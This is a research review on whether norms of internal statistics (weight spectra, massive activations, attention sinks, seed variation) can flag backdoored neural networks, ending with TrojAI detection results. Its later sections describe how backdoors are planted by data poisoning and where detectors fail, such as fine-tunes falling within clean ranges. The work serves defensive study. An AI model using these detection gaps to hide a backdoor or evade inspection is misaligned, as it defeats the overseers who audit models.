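The exponent also varies between matrices within a model. *Dimension-Corrected Hitting Times for Heavy-Tailed Spectral Emergence in Neural Optimizer Dynamics* (2026) scanned 168 matrices in a small Qwen model and found that 94% had lower exponents than matching random matrices. The gap was widest in the query and key matrices, which determine what each attention head attends to. *One LR Doesn't Fit All* (2026) also describes heavier tails in query and key matrices than in feed-forward layers. The optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight updates, also affects the tails. In the small networks trained for *Dimension-Corrected Hitting Times*, heavy tails appeared under the common optimisers Adam and AdamW, but not under plain gradient descent at the settings tested.

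Ding found a similar split in the weights. The shape parameter k varies little in feed-forward layers but a good deal in query and key matrices. Its median is between 1.10 and 1.16 in five models whose attention heads share keys (grouped-query attention), and between 0.76 and 0.99 in two models whose heads each have their own keys. Attention design is a plausible cause, but the two models with separate keys are both OLMo models from one developer, so something else in that developer's recipe could equally explain the difference.

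The effects of different covariates can be hard to tell apart, as those of size and learning rate are in the Pythia models. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, trained these models in a range of sizes on the same text. The median k of their combined query, key and value matrices is 1.05 in the smallest model and higher in the larger ones, up to 1.18. But the smaller models also had higher learning rates, meaning that each update changed their weights more. Ding finds that k roughly follows the number of updates times the learning rate times the weight decay (a steady pull of the weights toward zero), and notes that this cannot be separated from the effect of size using these data.

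The typical size of a weight varies more than the shape of the distribution, differing by nearly a factor of ten across Ding's families. In a typical block, the largest weight is about 7 times the 99th percentile in Pythia-160M but about 28 times in OLMo-1-7B. *Data Predictability Shapes Weibull Weight-Scale Growth in Transformer Training* (2026) links the growth of weights to how predictable the next word is in the training text, although the relationship does not hold for code.

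### Massive activations

Most large language models have a few activations that are thousands of times larger than the rest. A common definition counts an activation as "massive" if its absolute value exceeds 100 and is more than 1,000 times the median for the same token. In the broadest survey, *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran the same 5,000 texts, about 19.5 million tokens, through 27 models and recorded the largest absolute activation in each. Twenty of the 24 models in their main analysis had massive activations by the common definition.

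The largest value is a property of the model much more than of the text. When Chen and colleagues repeated the measurement on random subsets of 1,000 texts, the results for any one model varied by about 10% at most. Between models the differences are enormous, even at roughly 30 billion weights:

| Model | Developer | Design | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Alibaba | Mixture of experts | 132 |
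| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Alibaba | Mixture of experts | 1,512 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Alibaba | Dense | about 1,850 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Alibaba | Dense | 30,848 |
| Qwen3-32B | Alibaba | Dense | 35,328 |
| Gemma-2-27B | Google | Dense | at least 157,696 |
| Gemma-3-27B (chat version) | Google | Dense | 696,320 |

In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks, while a dense model uses all its weights for every token. If we took logarithms of these seven values and set limits at the mean plus and minus 1.96 standard deviations, the reference range would run from about 40 to about 4 million, and hardly any working model would fall outside it, whether or not it had been tampered with.

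Most of that spread comes from family and architecture. Both mixture-of-experts models have lower peaks than the dense model of the same generation, by factors of 23 and 14, but this is only two pairs, and the training recipes may differ in other ways. The peak can also rise or fall between generations. In Alibaba's models, it rose from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 and then fell sharply in Qwen3.5.

Larger models in a family usually have a higher peak. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports the same trend in Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3. Gemma 2 is an exception, because its 9-billion-weight model has a lower peak than its 2-billion-weight model.

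Training length and post-training matter much less. Ling-mini's peak rose steadily from 7,648 to 10,240 across four snapshots taken after 5, 10, 15 and 20 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5 into a chat assistant left the peak unchanged in the 1.5B model, raised it by 0.5% in the 7B model and lowered it by 28% in the 32B model. Chen and colleagues stress that all these comparisons are observational.

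How massive activations arise helps explain why architecture has such a strong influence. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), when a token's activations line up with one particular direction, a few early feed-forward blocks add a huge value, or spike, to the stream. The spike stays there through the middle layers because later layers only add to the total. Changing the feed-forward block, or the normalisation layers that rescale the stream before it enters each block, can therefore alter the spike's size drastically. Within one model, the spike is very steady. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that in Qwen3-4B it keeps nearly the same size and direction whatever the input.

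### Attention sinks

Attention heads often place most of their attention on the first token, even when that token only marks the start of the text. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that sinks are useful because they limit how much heads mix information between tokens. Too much mixing would make the tokens hard to tell apart, so a head with nothing to contribute can put its attention on a token that carries almost no information. One head in Gemma 7B does this unless the previous token is an apostrophe.

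Published figures for attention sinks look inconsistent mainly because researchers measure different things:

- **Heads where the first token ranks highest.** *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, cites a figure of 98% for Llama and similar models.
- **Heads above a cut-off.** Barbero and colleagues count the heads that give the first token more than 30% of their attention on average. In Llama 3.1 405B, about 80% do.
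- **Average share of attention.** *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites 46.7% for a 15-billion-weight model, with 83% in its most extreme layer. Its own models, about ten thousand times smaller, average 31.6%, although single training runs ranged from 9% to 46%.

*Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) also uses the average share, which is the easiest of the three to turn into a norm because it has no cut-off.

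A reference range would also have to specify the input text, down to the token. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) tested five models on a single repeated word, and the share of heads above the 30% cut-off was zero in every model. Inserting one different word raised the share to 0.68–0.80 in Llama-2-7B and 0.42–0.55 in Qwen2-7B, but left it near zero in Pythia-1B. The differences between families may not be the same on ordinary prose.

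Barbero and colleagues predicted on theoretical grounds that larger models and models trained on longer texts would need stronger attention sinks, because both have more mixing between tokens to limit. Measurements on the Llama 3.1 family and on models they trained themselves matched this prediction. They also found that always placing the start marker first during training changes how a model builds its sink, so measuring such a model without the marker could make it look abnormal even if it is clean.

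### Growth with depth

Because every layer adds to the residual stream, its norm (the length of the activation vector) tends to grow across layers. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) found that, across the layers it analysed, the norm grew by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B. These factors are much closer together than the peaks of massive activations, but three models are too few to establish a reference range.

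The growth is at least regular. *LayerRoPE* (2026) found that about 99% of the learned multipliers in the normalisation layers of 16 language models follow a shared path from layer to layer. A normative model could plot expected values against depth, much as a growth chart plots them against age, with a curve for each architecture. New designs would need new curves. For example, *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) changes how layers write to the residual stream, which cut the stream's norm about 120-fold in one configuration.

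A single unusual token can also distort a statistic averaged over many tokens. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) compared sixteen models with a reference value, and in the default measurement only Gemma-3-12B exceeded it. The cause was a spike at the first token, which was elevenfold at layer 7. After the researchers scaled all token vectors to the same length, Gemma fell below the reference value like the other fifteen models. Without that scaling, an analyst would have wrongly flagged Gemma, an ordinary Google release.

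### How often features fire

A feature's firing rate is the share of tokens on which it is active. Firing rates are harder to compare across families than the other statistics, because each model, and usually each layer, needs its own sparse autoencoder. Whoever trains the autoencoder also controls, directly or through a penalty, how many features can be active at once. If 50 of 16,000 features are active on each token, the average firing rate is 0.3% regardless of the model.

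The rate of a single feature, such as one for French text, would be more informative. But two autoencoders number their features differently and may divide up concepts differently, so an analyst has to match the features before comparing rates. The analyst can avoid this matching by using one autoencoder for a base model and all its fine-tunes, as long as fine-tuning has not changed the features too much.

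### How many independent models are there?

A norm that covered all of these statistics would need to account for the model's family, size, attention design, normalisation and use of experts, as well as its starting weights, optimiser settings, training data and post-training. Anyone who downloads a model can read its architecture from the files, but the training history is often secret. The training text is undisclosed for five of Ding's twelve models, and for one of these, Mistral-7B, even the amount is unknown.

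Estimating the effects of so many covariates takes a large sample of models. Zhang and colleagues put the number of language models on public platforms in the hundreds of thousands, but most of these descend from a small number of base models. Fine-tunes of the same base have nearly the same internal statistics, so counting them separately overstates the sample size.

A standard formula from survey statistics shows how little the copies add. With n models in equal groups of m per base, the effective sample size is

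n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the share of the variation that lies between bases. Take the 128 models from eight bases, assume sixteen per base, and suppose that ρ is 0.9. The effective sample size is 128 / 14.5, or about 9. With 10,000 fine-tunes of the same eight bases it is still about 9. Only new bases can raise it much further. (If the aim is to judge fine-tunes of one particular base, its other fine-tunes are the right population, and the calculation is different.)

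The number of model families in a study can overstate how varied its models are. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) looked for additional, weaker sinks in eleven families and found them in six, all from Alibaba's Qwen line. The eleven families derive from base models by four developers. The eight families in Chen and colleagues' survey also come from four developers, and four of its 24 main checkpoints are snapshots of a single model in training.

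A rough count of models with 7 to 9 billion weights, one of the most popular sizes, gives 17 separately pretrained models from eight developers. It pools the models examined by Zhang and colleagues, Ding, Chen and colleagues, Barbero and colleagues and *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, and counts each generation once. Others of this size exist, but the total would have to be about seven times larger to reach the 120 that clinical laboratories look for. Five of the 17 are successive generations of Qwen, which probably share a good deal of data and method. At around 30 billion weights, the table of massive activations has seven models from two developers. The shortage is unlikely to ease quickly, because each new model requires a full pretraining run, which took between 300 billion and 36 trillion tokens for Ding's models.

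Researchers who need a larger population can train a model zoo, a collection of many networks, usually small, whose training recipes they know and control. The 100 digit-reading networks of Mason-Williams and colleagues are a modest example, and their published averages are enough to estimate a reference range. In the first layer, α averages 4.82 with a standard deviation of about 0.25. If the values follow a bell curve, 95% of networks should fall between 4.3 and 5.3, a much narrower range than 2 to 6. In the output layer, however, the standard deviation is about 8, probably because the matrix has only ten nonzero eigenvalues to fit.

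A zoo like this gives a true norm from a sample close to the clinical minimum, but only for networks of the same design, trained in the same way on the same task. Because training is expensive, most zoos contain small models, so the best norms are for models that people are least likely to download.

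## How much do a model's internals change when only the random seed changes?

The random seed determines a model's starting weights and the order of its training data. Changing it is the smallest change that produces a separately trained model, so repeated runs of one recipe show the narrowest reference range a statistic could have. Including models from other developers and with other architectures will only widen that range. Statistics that describe a whole layer or a whole model vary fairly little between runs, but a single neuron, identified by its position, can't have a useful range.

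### Why "neuron 512" has no fixed meaning

Take a tiny network that receives a number x and passes it to two hidden neurons, the ones between the input and the output:

neuron 1 = max(0, 2x)
neuron 2 = max(0, x − 1)
output = 3 × neuron 1 − 5 × neuron 2

If x is 2, the neurons' activations are 4 and 1, and the output is 12 − 5 = 7. Now swap the two neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing weights:

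neuron 1 = max(0, x − 1)
neuron 2 = max(0, 2x)
output = −5 × neuron 1 + 3 × neuron 2

The activations are now 1 and 4, but the output is still 7, and the two networks also give the same output for every other x. This property is called permutation symmetry. A layer of n neurons has n! equivalent orderings, which is a number with more than 13,000 digits for the 4,096 neurons in one layer of GPT-2 medium. The attention heads within a layer and the features of a sparse autoencoder can be reordered in the same way.

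Training starts from random weights, and nothing in the training procedure favours one position in a layer over another. The neuron that responds to commas might be at position 512 in one run and position 3,077 in the next. A range for neuron 512 measured over a thousand runs would therefore match the range for neuron 513, apart from sampling error, because both would describe the spread of all the neurons in that layer. It would be like recording one blood value per person without noting whether it was sodium or cholesterol.

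*Temporal-Attention Head Specialization During Video Diffusion Training* (2026) compared two runs of a 760-million-weight video-generation model. Five specialised attention heads had the same position in both runs, compared with 0.82 expected by chance. But all five were in the first layer, where specialised heads repeatedly appeared, and within that layer the overlap was no greater than chance. A layer can therefore have a consistent role across runs even when the positions of its specialised heads vary.

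When models share their starting weights, neurons at the same position correspond to each other. Every fine-tune of a base model starts with the same neuron 512, and ordinary fine-tuning does not reorder the neurons.

### Repeating the same training run

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, trained 25 copies of BERT-Base, an early language model from Google, with different starting weights and data orders. They mainly measured test scores rather than internals, but their comparison with Google's original BERT is relevant to reference ranges. On most tasks, the original scored within the range of the 25 copies. However, it scored higher than all of them at recognising duplicate questions and lower on SQuAD, a reading test.

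The original BERT was not tampered with. Google trained it on an earlier version of the text and mostly on shorter passages, which may be enough to explain the difference. Chance may also have contributed, since another run of the same recipe would have a 2 in 26 chance, or about 8%, of scoring higher or lower than all 25 copies on any one test.

In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) built a similar collection by extending EleutherAI's Pythia models to ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. At each saved snapshot, they computed statistics such as the average size of the weights and the spread of their singular values, the stretching factors used to compute the power-law exponent. They then converted each statistic to a z-score relative to the ten runs of the same size, in effect using the seeds as a reference population.

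A statistical model sorted the snapshots into five states according to these z-scores. In 48 of the 50 runs, training passed through the states in order. The other two runs, seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-weight model, left one state too early, skipped another and later returned to an earlier one. These two runs also had sudden spikes in training loss, and were the only ones whose accuracy on any of four tests was more than two standard deviations from the mean for their size. Their weight statistics began to deviate long before their accuracy dropped.

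It is encouraging that simple weight statistics identified two abnormal runs. But these runs had gone badly wrong, whereas a backdoor leaves ordinary performance intact and may disturb the weights far less. Ten runs are also too few to establish a robust norm. In a group that small, two runs can never both lie more than two standard deviations from the mean in the same direction, because each inflates the standard deviation used to judge the other.

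Models trained from different seeds can also behave quite differently despite having similar accuracy. Van der Wal and colleagues compared such models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions and found agreement of only about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token probabilities of models trained from different seeds. These became more alike early in training, then diverged, then slowly converged again. Larger models reconverged faster, and the smaller ones never did. A population of small models may therefore exaggerate how much the predictions of large models depend on the seed.

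### Which neurons, heads and features recur?

A neuron in one training run may have a counterpart at a different position in another. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for such counterparts in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* by running 100 million tokens through five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds. For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each of the other four whose activations correlated with it most strongly. They averaged the four correlations and subtracted the average obtained after randomly mixing the neurons of each layer. They called a neuron universal if the difference was above 0.5.

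Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium counted as universal. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled threshold, so the exact share means little. Most of the universal neurons had a recognisable function, such as responding to a particular letter or to medical text. A later study of five GPT-2 models, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), found that more than 80% of universal neurons remained universal later in training, and that disabling universal neurons significantly harmed the models' predictions.

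Attention heads recur more reliably, but not in every layer. For *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained about 1,200 small language models of 26 designs, usually 50 per design. They compared each head's attention patterns with those of every head in the same layer of another run and kept the best match. In one eight-layer design, the average similarity was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. Heads in the early and late layers also resemble one another more, so part of their higher similarity across runs may come from being easy to match.

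The match was worse on longer prompts, even though none exceeded 50 tokens. When Bali and colleagues trained deeper models, the match was better with AdamW, which keeps the weights smaller, than with Adam, although the choice of optimiser hardly affected the models' predictions. Optimiser settings are therefore a covariate even for the amount of variation between seeds.

Sparse autoencoders add another source of variation because each has its own seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, kept the language model, the text and its order fixed and changed only the autoencoder's starting weights. Each feature has one vector that determines when it fires and another that determines what it adds to the reconstruction. They counted a feature as shared if both vectors matched those of the same feature in another autoencoder with a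 cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical directions.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, repeated the comparison with 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. Their figure is higher, probably in part because they compared only the second vector and their autoencoders had half as many features as Paulo and Belrose's smaller ones.

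| Unit | Model | Whose seed changed | Share that recurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | GPT-2 medium | The language model's | 1.3% |
| Neuron | GPT-2 small | The language model's | 4.2% |
| Neuron | Pythia-160M | The language model's | 1.3% |
| Feature | Pythia-160M | The autoencoder's | 42% |
| Feature | Llama 3 8B | The autoencoder's | 30% |
| Feature | GPT-2 | The autoencoder's | 75% on average |

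Each of the last three rows compares several autoencoders on a single model, so these rows show measurement error rather than variation between models. A reference range for feature usage would have to be wide enough to include both this error and the real differences between models.

In Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment, 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other autoencoders, and 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable features fired less often, had less effect on the model's predictions, and mostly responded to surface details such as punctuation and word fragments. More training reduced their number, but about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

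An older type of autoencoder had almost no unstable features, but it reconstructed the model's activations less accurately. Good reconstruction does not guarantee reproducible features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on small samples of Gemma-2-2B's activations with one trained on 500 million tokens. With 50 million tokens, reconstruction was generally very close to that of the full version, but only 29% of the features matched. With 5 million, reconstruction was only modestly worse, but just 2% of the features matched.

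### Why whole layers can agree when single neurons do not

Researchers often compare whole layers using centred kernel alignment (CKA). They run the same inputs through two models and make a table for each, with an entry for every pair of inputs. To compute an entry, they multiply each neuron's activations on the two inputs and add up the products over all the neurons, after shifting each neuron's average to zero. If K and L are the two tables, then

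CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² × Σ L_ij²).

The result is 1 if the tables are proportional. Every entry is a sum over neurons, so reordering the neurons leaves it unchanged.

Rotating the activations leaves CKA unchanged too. Suppose two neurons in model A represent four words by the activations (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), which form a square. Model B represents them with the same square rotated by 45 degrees. The distances between the words are the same in both models, so CKA is 1. But each of A's neurons is active for only two words, while each of B's is active for all four. In a layer with thousands of neurons, a rotation can preserve every distance and leave the two models' individual neurons with hardly any resemblance.

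Gerasimov and colleagues found something similar in sparse autoencoders. Individual unstable features rarely reappeared in other runs, but as a group they occupied nearly the same region of activation space in every run. Each autoencoder seems to divide that shared region into features differently. The researchers saw the same effect in an artificial dataset with known features, where features that pointed in independent directions almost always reappeared, while those crowded into a single plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

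Repeated runs of language models also agree better at this level. Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream was more stable across seeds than the attention heads that feed it. They compared the streams using CKA and the heads using their attention patterns, so the two sets of scores are not quite on the same scale. *Logic Before Language* (2026) used CKA to compare every pair of layers within a model, and the resulting tables were very similar across three seeds.

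Stitching is another test of agreement. Researchers run an input through the early layers of one model, apply a trained linear map, and feed the result into the later layers of another. Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work in which the combined model performed nearly as well as the originals, and other studies that found very little similarity between runs. Even a successful stitch does not show that individual neurons correspond, because the linear map can undo any reordering or rotation.

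The best-known claim of convergence, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh and colleagues, 2024), covers models that differ in much more than their random seed. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the hypothesis is that increasingly capable models converge on a shared statistical representation of the world, even if their architectures and training data differ or one processes images and the other text. The main evidence comes from comparing nearest neighbours. For each input, researchers list the k other inputs closest to it in each model and count how many appear on both lists.

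*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) argues that part of the apparent convergence comes from how researchers measure it. The similarity score expected by chance depends on the width of the layers, and deeper models offer more pairs of layers to choose from, which raises the best score. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues randomly re-paired the inputs and calculated the scores that chance alone would produce. After this correction, CKA and other global measures largely stopped rising with model size, but agreement about nearest neighbours kept rising. The representations in larger models are increasingly similar in which items are close together, but not in how far apart they are. Gröger and colleagues regard this as a refinement of the hypothesis rather than a refutation.

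Even the agreement about neighbours may be coarse. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) describes work by Koepke and colleagues on how far vision and language models agree about each item's k nearest neighbours. On larger test sets, the overlap fell sharply if k stayed the same, but held steady if k grew in proportion. With k fixed at ten, the neighbours are the nearest 1% of a thousand items but only 0.01% of a hundred thousand.

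This dispute is about models of different designs and sizes, and its outcome doesn't affect the agreement between models of one design trained from different seeds. It does matter to any reference range for similarity scores, which would need width, depth and the number of test inputs as covariates.

Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, found both strong agreement between models and strong individuality in their attention. They measured how much attention each token in a document receives across all of a model's heads, giving more weight to heads that write larger values from that token. Across 67 models and 850 documents, a model's ranking of the tokens correlated at 0.87 with the average of the other models. The correlation was 0.02 when that average came from a different document. Among ten runs of Pythia-410M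 with different seeds, each run correlated at 0.94 with the average of the other nine.

Models differ far more in how they divide attention among their heads. Maiorca and colleagues grouped the heads by depth and compared the division on two halves of the documents. The correlation was 0.99 within a model but 0.37 between models of different architectures.

They also offer an explanation for the agreement about tokens. They prove that two models must respond similarly to small changes in each input token if they make nearly the same predictions and their outputs change smoothly with the inputs. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, these responses correlated at 0.64 with the attention that the tokens received. A model's predictions thus constrain how much each token matters overall, but not which heads produce that effect.

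Fine-tuning changes the token ranking even less than a new seed does, which makes the narrow range across seeds less useful for detecting tampering. The rankings of base models and their chat versions correlated at 0.97, compared with 0.90 for pairs of Pythia-410M runs, although the Pythia comparison used somewhat longer stretches of text, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, a range wide enough to include different seeds would probably include most fine-tunes too, and an attacker can add a backdoor by fine-tuning.

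### Statistics that ignore order

The simplest way to compare separately trained models without relying on position is to use a statistic that does not depend on order, such as a sum, average, maximum or histogram. The power-law exponent, the Weibull shape parameter and the largest activation are all statistics of this kind, so each can have a reference range across seeds.

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) applies the same idea to heads that attend to the previous token. It records the strongest previous-token attention found in any head at each snapshot of a Pythia model. In every seed, this attention began to change at around 1,000 training steps.

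These summaries discard information about how the parts fit together. For example, a histogram of weights does not show which neurons each weight connects. Researchers in TrojAI, a US government programme on detecting backdoored models, measured the effect of this loss on one set of small networks. A classifier that used histograms of the weights and eigenvalues reached an AUC of 0.67. Another, which read the raw weights in a way that does not depend on the order of the neurons, reached 0.80. But the second classifier needs so much memory that it could not process ten layers of 1,000 × 1,000 weights on a 24-gigabyte graphics card.

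### Sorting the weights

Sorting the weights in each matrix from smallest to largest is a compromise that keeps every value but discards its position in the matrix. Entry 1,000 in the sorted list is then the thousandth-smallest weight in every model, whichever neurons it connects.

The TrojAI researchers tested this with a logistic regression, which multiplies each entry by its own coefficient and adds the results. They fitted it to models labelled as clean or backdoored, once with sorted weights and once with unsorted weights, and kept the rest of the method the same.

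| Starting weights | Network and images | AUC, unsorted | AUC, sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Small convolutional network, handwritten digits | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Random | ResNet, photographs in 10 classes | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Random | ResNet, photographs in 100 classes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Random | Vision transformer, traffic signs | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Pretrained | MobileNet, street scenes | 0.96 | 0.94 |
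| Pretrained | ResNet, street scenes | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Pretrained | Vision transformer, street scenes | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Sorting the weights helped with three of the four groups of models trained from random starts. It made each regression coefficient apply to the same rank in the distribution, instead of to a weight that had a different function in every model. For the ResNet with 100 classes, the unsorted version was already perfect. Permutation symmetry doesn't rule this out, because some neurons, such as the output neurons, stand for fixed classes and so have the same order in every run.

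The pretrained networks in each group began from shared weights, so their weights were already in matching positions. A backdoor could then show up as a small change in particular weights, which sorting can hide. For example, if tampering raises one weight from 0.30 to 0.32 and lowers another from 0.32 to 0.30, the sorted list of weights stays the same.

Sorting does not always lower the AUC. On the full set of street-scene models, the sorted and unsorted versions both had an AUC of 0.99, but on a set of question-answering language models, sorting lowered it from 0.97 to 0.81. An analyst therefore needs to know whether the models share an ancestor before choosing a statistic.

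In a separate experiment, the researchers trained 400 clothing classifiers from random starts. With sorted weights, 20 labelled models were enough for an AUC above 0.95, and the AUC reached up to 0.99 even when the test models had a different type of trigger from the training models. All of these results come from detectors trained on labelled backdoored models. Sorting would apply equally well to a true reference range, with limits for each rank computed from clean models alone, but these AUCs do not measure how well such a range would detect backdoors.

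### Matching units between models

The most ambitious approach is to find each unit's counterpart before comparing models. In the two-neuron network, neuron 1 in one version matches neuron 2 in the other because they have the same weights. For larger sets, Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. After matching, an analyst could in principle measure how often the feature for legal citations fires in each of many models and compute a range.

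The algorithm pairs every unit with another, even if no real counterpart exists, so the analyst also needs to set a minimum similarity. Gurnee and colleagues' criterion would leave only 1% to 4% of neurons with a reference range. Shared starting weights can also make matching look more successful than it is. Gemma Scope is a public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma models. Paulo and Belrose learned that its developers had started every autoencoder from the same seed, and suspect that another group's success in matching features between layers of those models depended on this.

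A more basic problem with using matching to detect tampering is that clean models also have many unmatched features. Even with nine autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model, Paulo and Belrose found that about 35% of features appeared in only one. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiment, the unstable 10% comes to about 1,600 features in each autoencoder. A feature that responds to a backdoor's trigger should have no counterpart in clean models, but it would be only one more unmatched feature among these.

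## Can weight statistics tell backdoored models from clean ones?

Weight statistics have separated backdoored models from clean ones almost perfectly in several collections of small models. But nearly all of these results come from classifiers trained on labelled examples of both kinds, whereas a reference range is computed from clean models alone. There is much less evidence on reference ranges, and most of it is less encouraging.

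### Labelled examples or clean models only

A labelled classifier learns from many clean models and many deliberately backdoored ones, so it can pick out, from thousands of statistics, the few that differ between the two groups. A one-class detector, of which a reference range is the simplest kind, learns only from clean models. It has no information about which differences a backdoor would cause, so it flags any model that lies far from the clean ones. Its advantage is that nobody has to guess what kind of backdoor an attacker will use.

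Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, built a detector of each kind and tested both on the same models. For the labelled version, they trained 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored models for each task, choosing the triggers at random. They fed ten inputs to every model, joined each model's outputs into one list, and trained a small network to tell from it whether the model had a backdoor. The training also adjusted the ten inputs to make the two groups' outputs as different as possible.

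The one-class version trained the small network only on clean models. The network learned to give nearly every clean model a score above a cut-off, while keeping the cut-off as high as possible. Both versions measure a model's outputs rather than its internals, so the experiment compares the two designs but provides no direct evidence about weights.

| Task | How the trigger changes the input | AUC, clean models only | AUC, labelled models |
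|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Replaces a small part | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Handwritten digits | Blends into the whole image | 0.50 or less | 1.00 |
| Photographs | Replaces a small part | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| Photographs | Blends into the whole image | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| Spoken commands | Replaces a short stretch | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Spoken commands | Blends into the whole recording | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Electricity use | Replaces a few hours | 0.94 | 0.98 |
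| Electricity use | Blends into the whole record | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews | Adds one or two words | 0.50 or less | 0.89 |

The labelled detector also recognised types of attack that were missing from its training set. The one-class detector worked well on electricity records but did no better than guessing on film reviews. Xu and colleagues do not explain its failures.

One likely cause of the one-class detector's weaker results is that a detector trained only on clean models cannot learn which ten inputs would expose a backdoor. Another is that the defender's clean models differed from the clean models under test. Xu and colleagues assumed that a defender has little data, so they trained the defender's models on 2% of each dataset and the models under test on 50%. For photographs, the defender's clean models were 39% accurate and the clean models under test were 61% accurate. The labelled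 detector faced the same mismatch, but it could learn which differences to ignore. The one-class detector might therefore have done better with clean models that more closely matched those under test.

### How TrojAI made its models

The largest body of evidence on weights comes from TrojAI, a programme announced in 2019 by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives the final account of the programme. The organisers generated 19,264 models, about half of them backdoored. The smallest had a few small layers, and the largest were language models with up to 9 billion weights.

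TrojAI ran in rounds, each on one task, such as classifying images, answering questions or detecting malware. In each round, the organisers published a labelled training set of models and kept the test models secret. Competing teams submitted software, which the US standards institute NIST ran on sealed machines.

The organisers usually planted a backdoor by poisoning the training data. In the image rounds, they added a trigger to some pictures and changed their labels. They trained models from scratch where they could, because random starting weights make the models more varied and weight analysis harder. The later object detectors and all the large language models were fine-tuned from public models.

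Most of the results are for strong backdoors, because the organisers excluded models whose backdoor did not work reliably. Reese and colleagues later ran the submitted detectors, of all kinds, on some of the excluded models. In a question-answering round, the AUC typically fell by less than 0.05. In a language-model round, they tested four detectors that had scored a perfect 1.0, and the worst fell to roughly the level of guessing on models whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time.

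### From one number per model to thousands

A backdoored model has to react strongly to a small trigger, so its weights might be larger than usual. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, tested this idea on image classifiers from TrojAI's eleventh round. They computed the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) of each block of weights and averaged the norms over each model. The distributions for clean and backdoored models overlapped so heavily that using the average to identify backdoored models was no better than guessing. A reference range for this average would probably have flagged about as many clean models as backdoored ones.

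Huster and colleagues then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on all the separate norms. It labelled 64% of unseen models correctly. The norms therefore carry some information about backdoors, but this information lies in their pattern across the network, and learning that pattern required labelled models.

TrojAI teams took this much further. A team from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), which included Mahoney from the power-law research, computed a long list of statistics for each layer or channel:

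- the minimum, maximum, mean, median and standard deviation of the weights
- skewness and kurtosis, which describe how lopsided and how heavy-tailed the distribution is
- several norms and measures of matrix rank
- histograms and their entropy
- the largest singular values.

The team fed these statistics to classifiers such as random forests, trained on the labelled models.

Huster and colleagues used individual weights instead of summary statistics. They first found the 25 blocks of weights that best separated the labelled models. From these blocks, they selected the 1,000 individual weights with AUCs furthest from 0.5 and fitted a logistic regression to them. The experiments with sorted weights used this method. For fine-tuned models, they also subtracted the weights of the shared base model.

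The table gives the AUC of both methods by round. The last column shows the best result Reese and colleagues list for any method other than linear weight analysis.

| Round | Task | ICSI's weight statistics | Linear weight analysis | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | – | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image classification | – | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 12 | Malware detection | 0.99 | – | – |
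| 13 | Object detection | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
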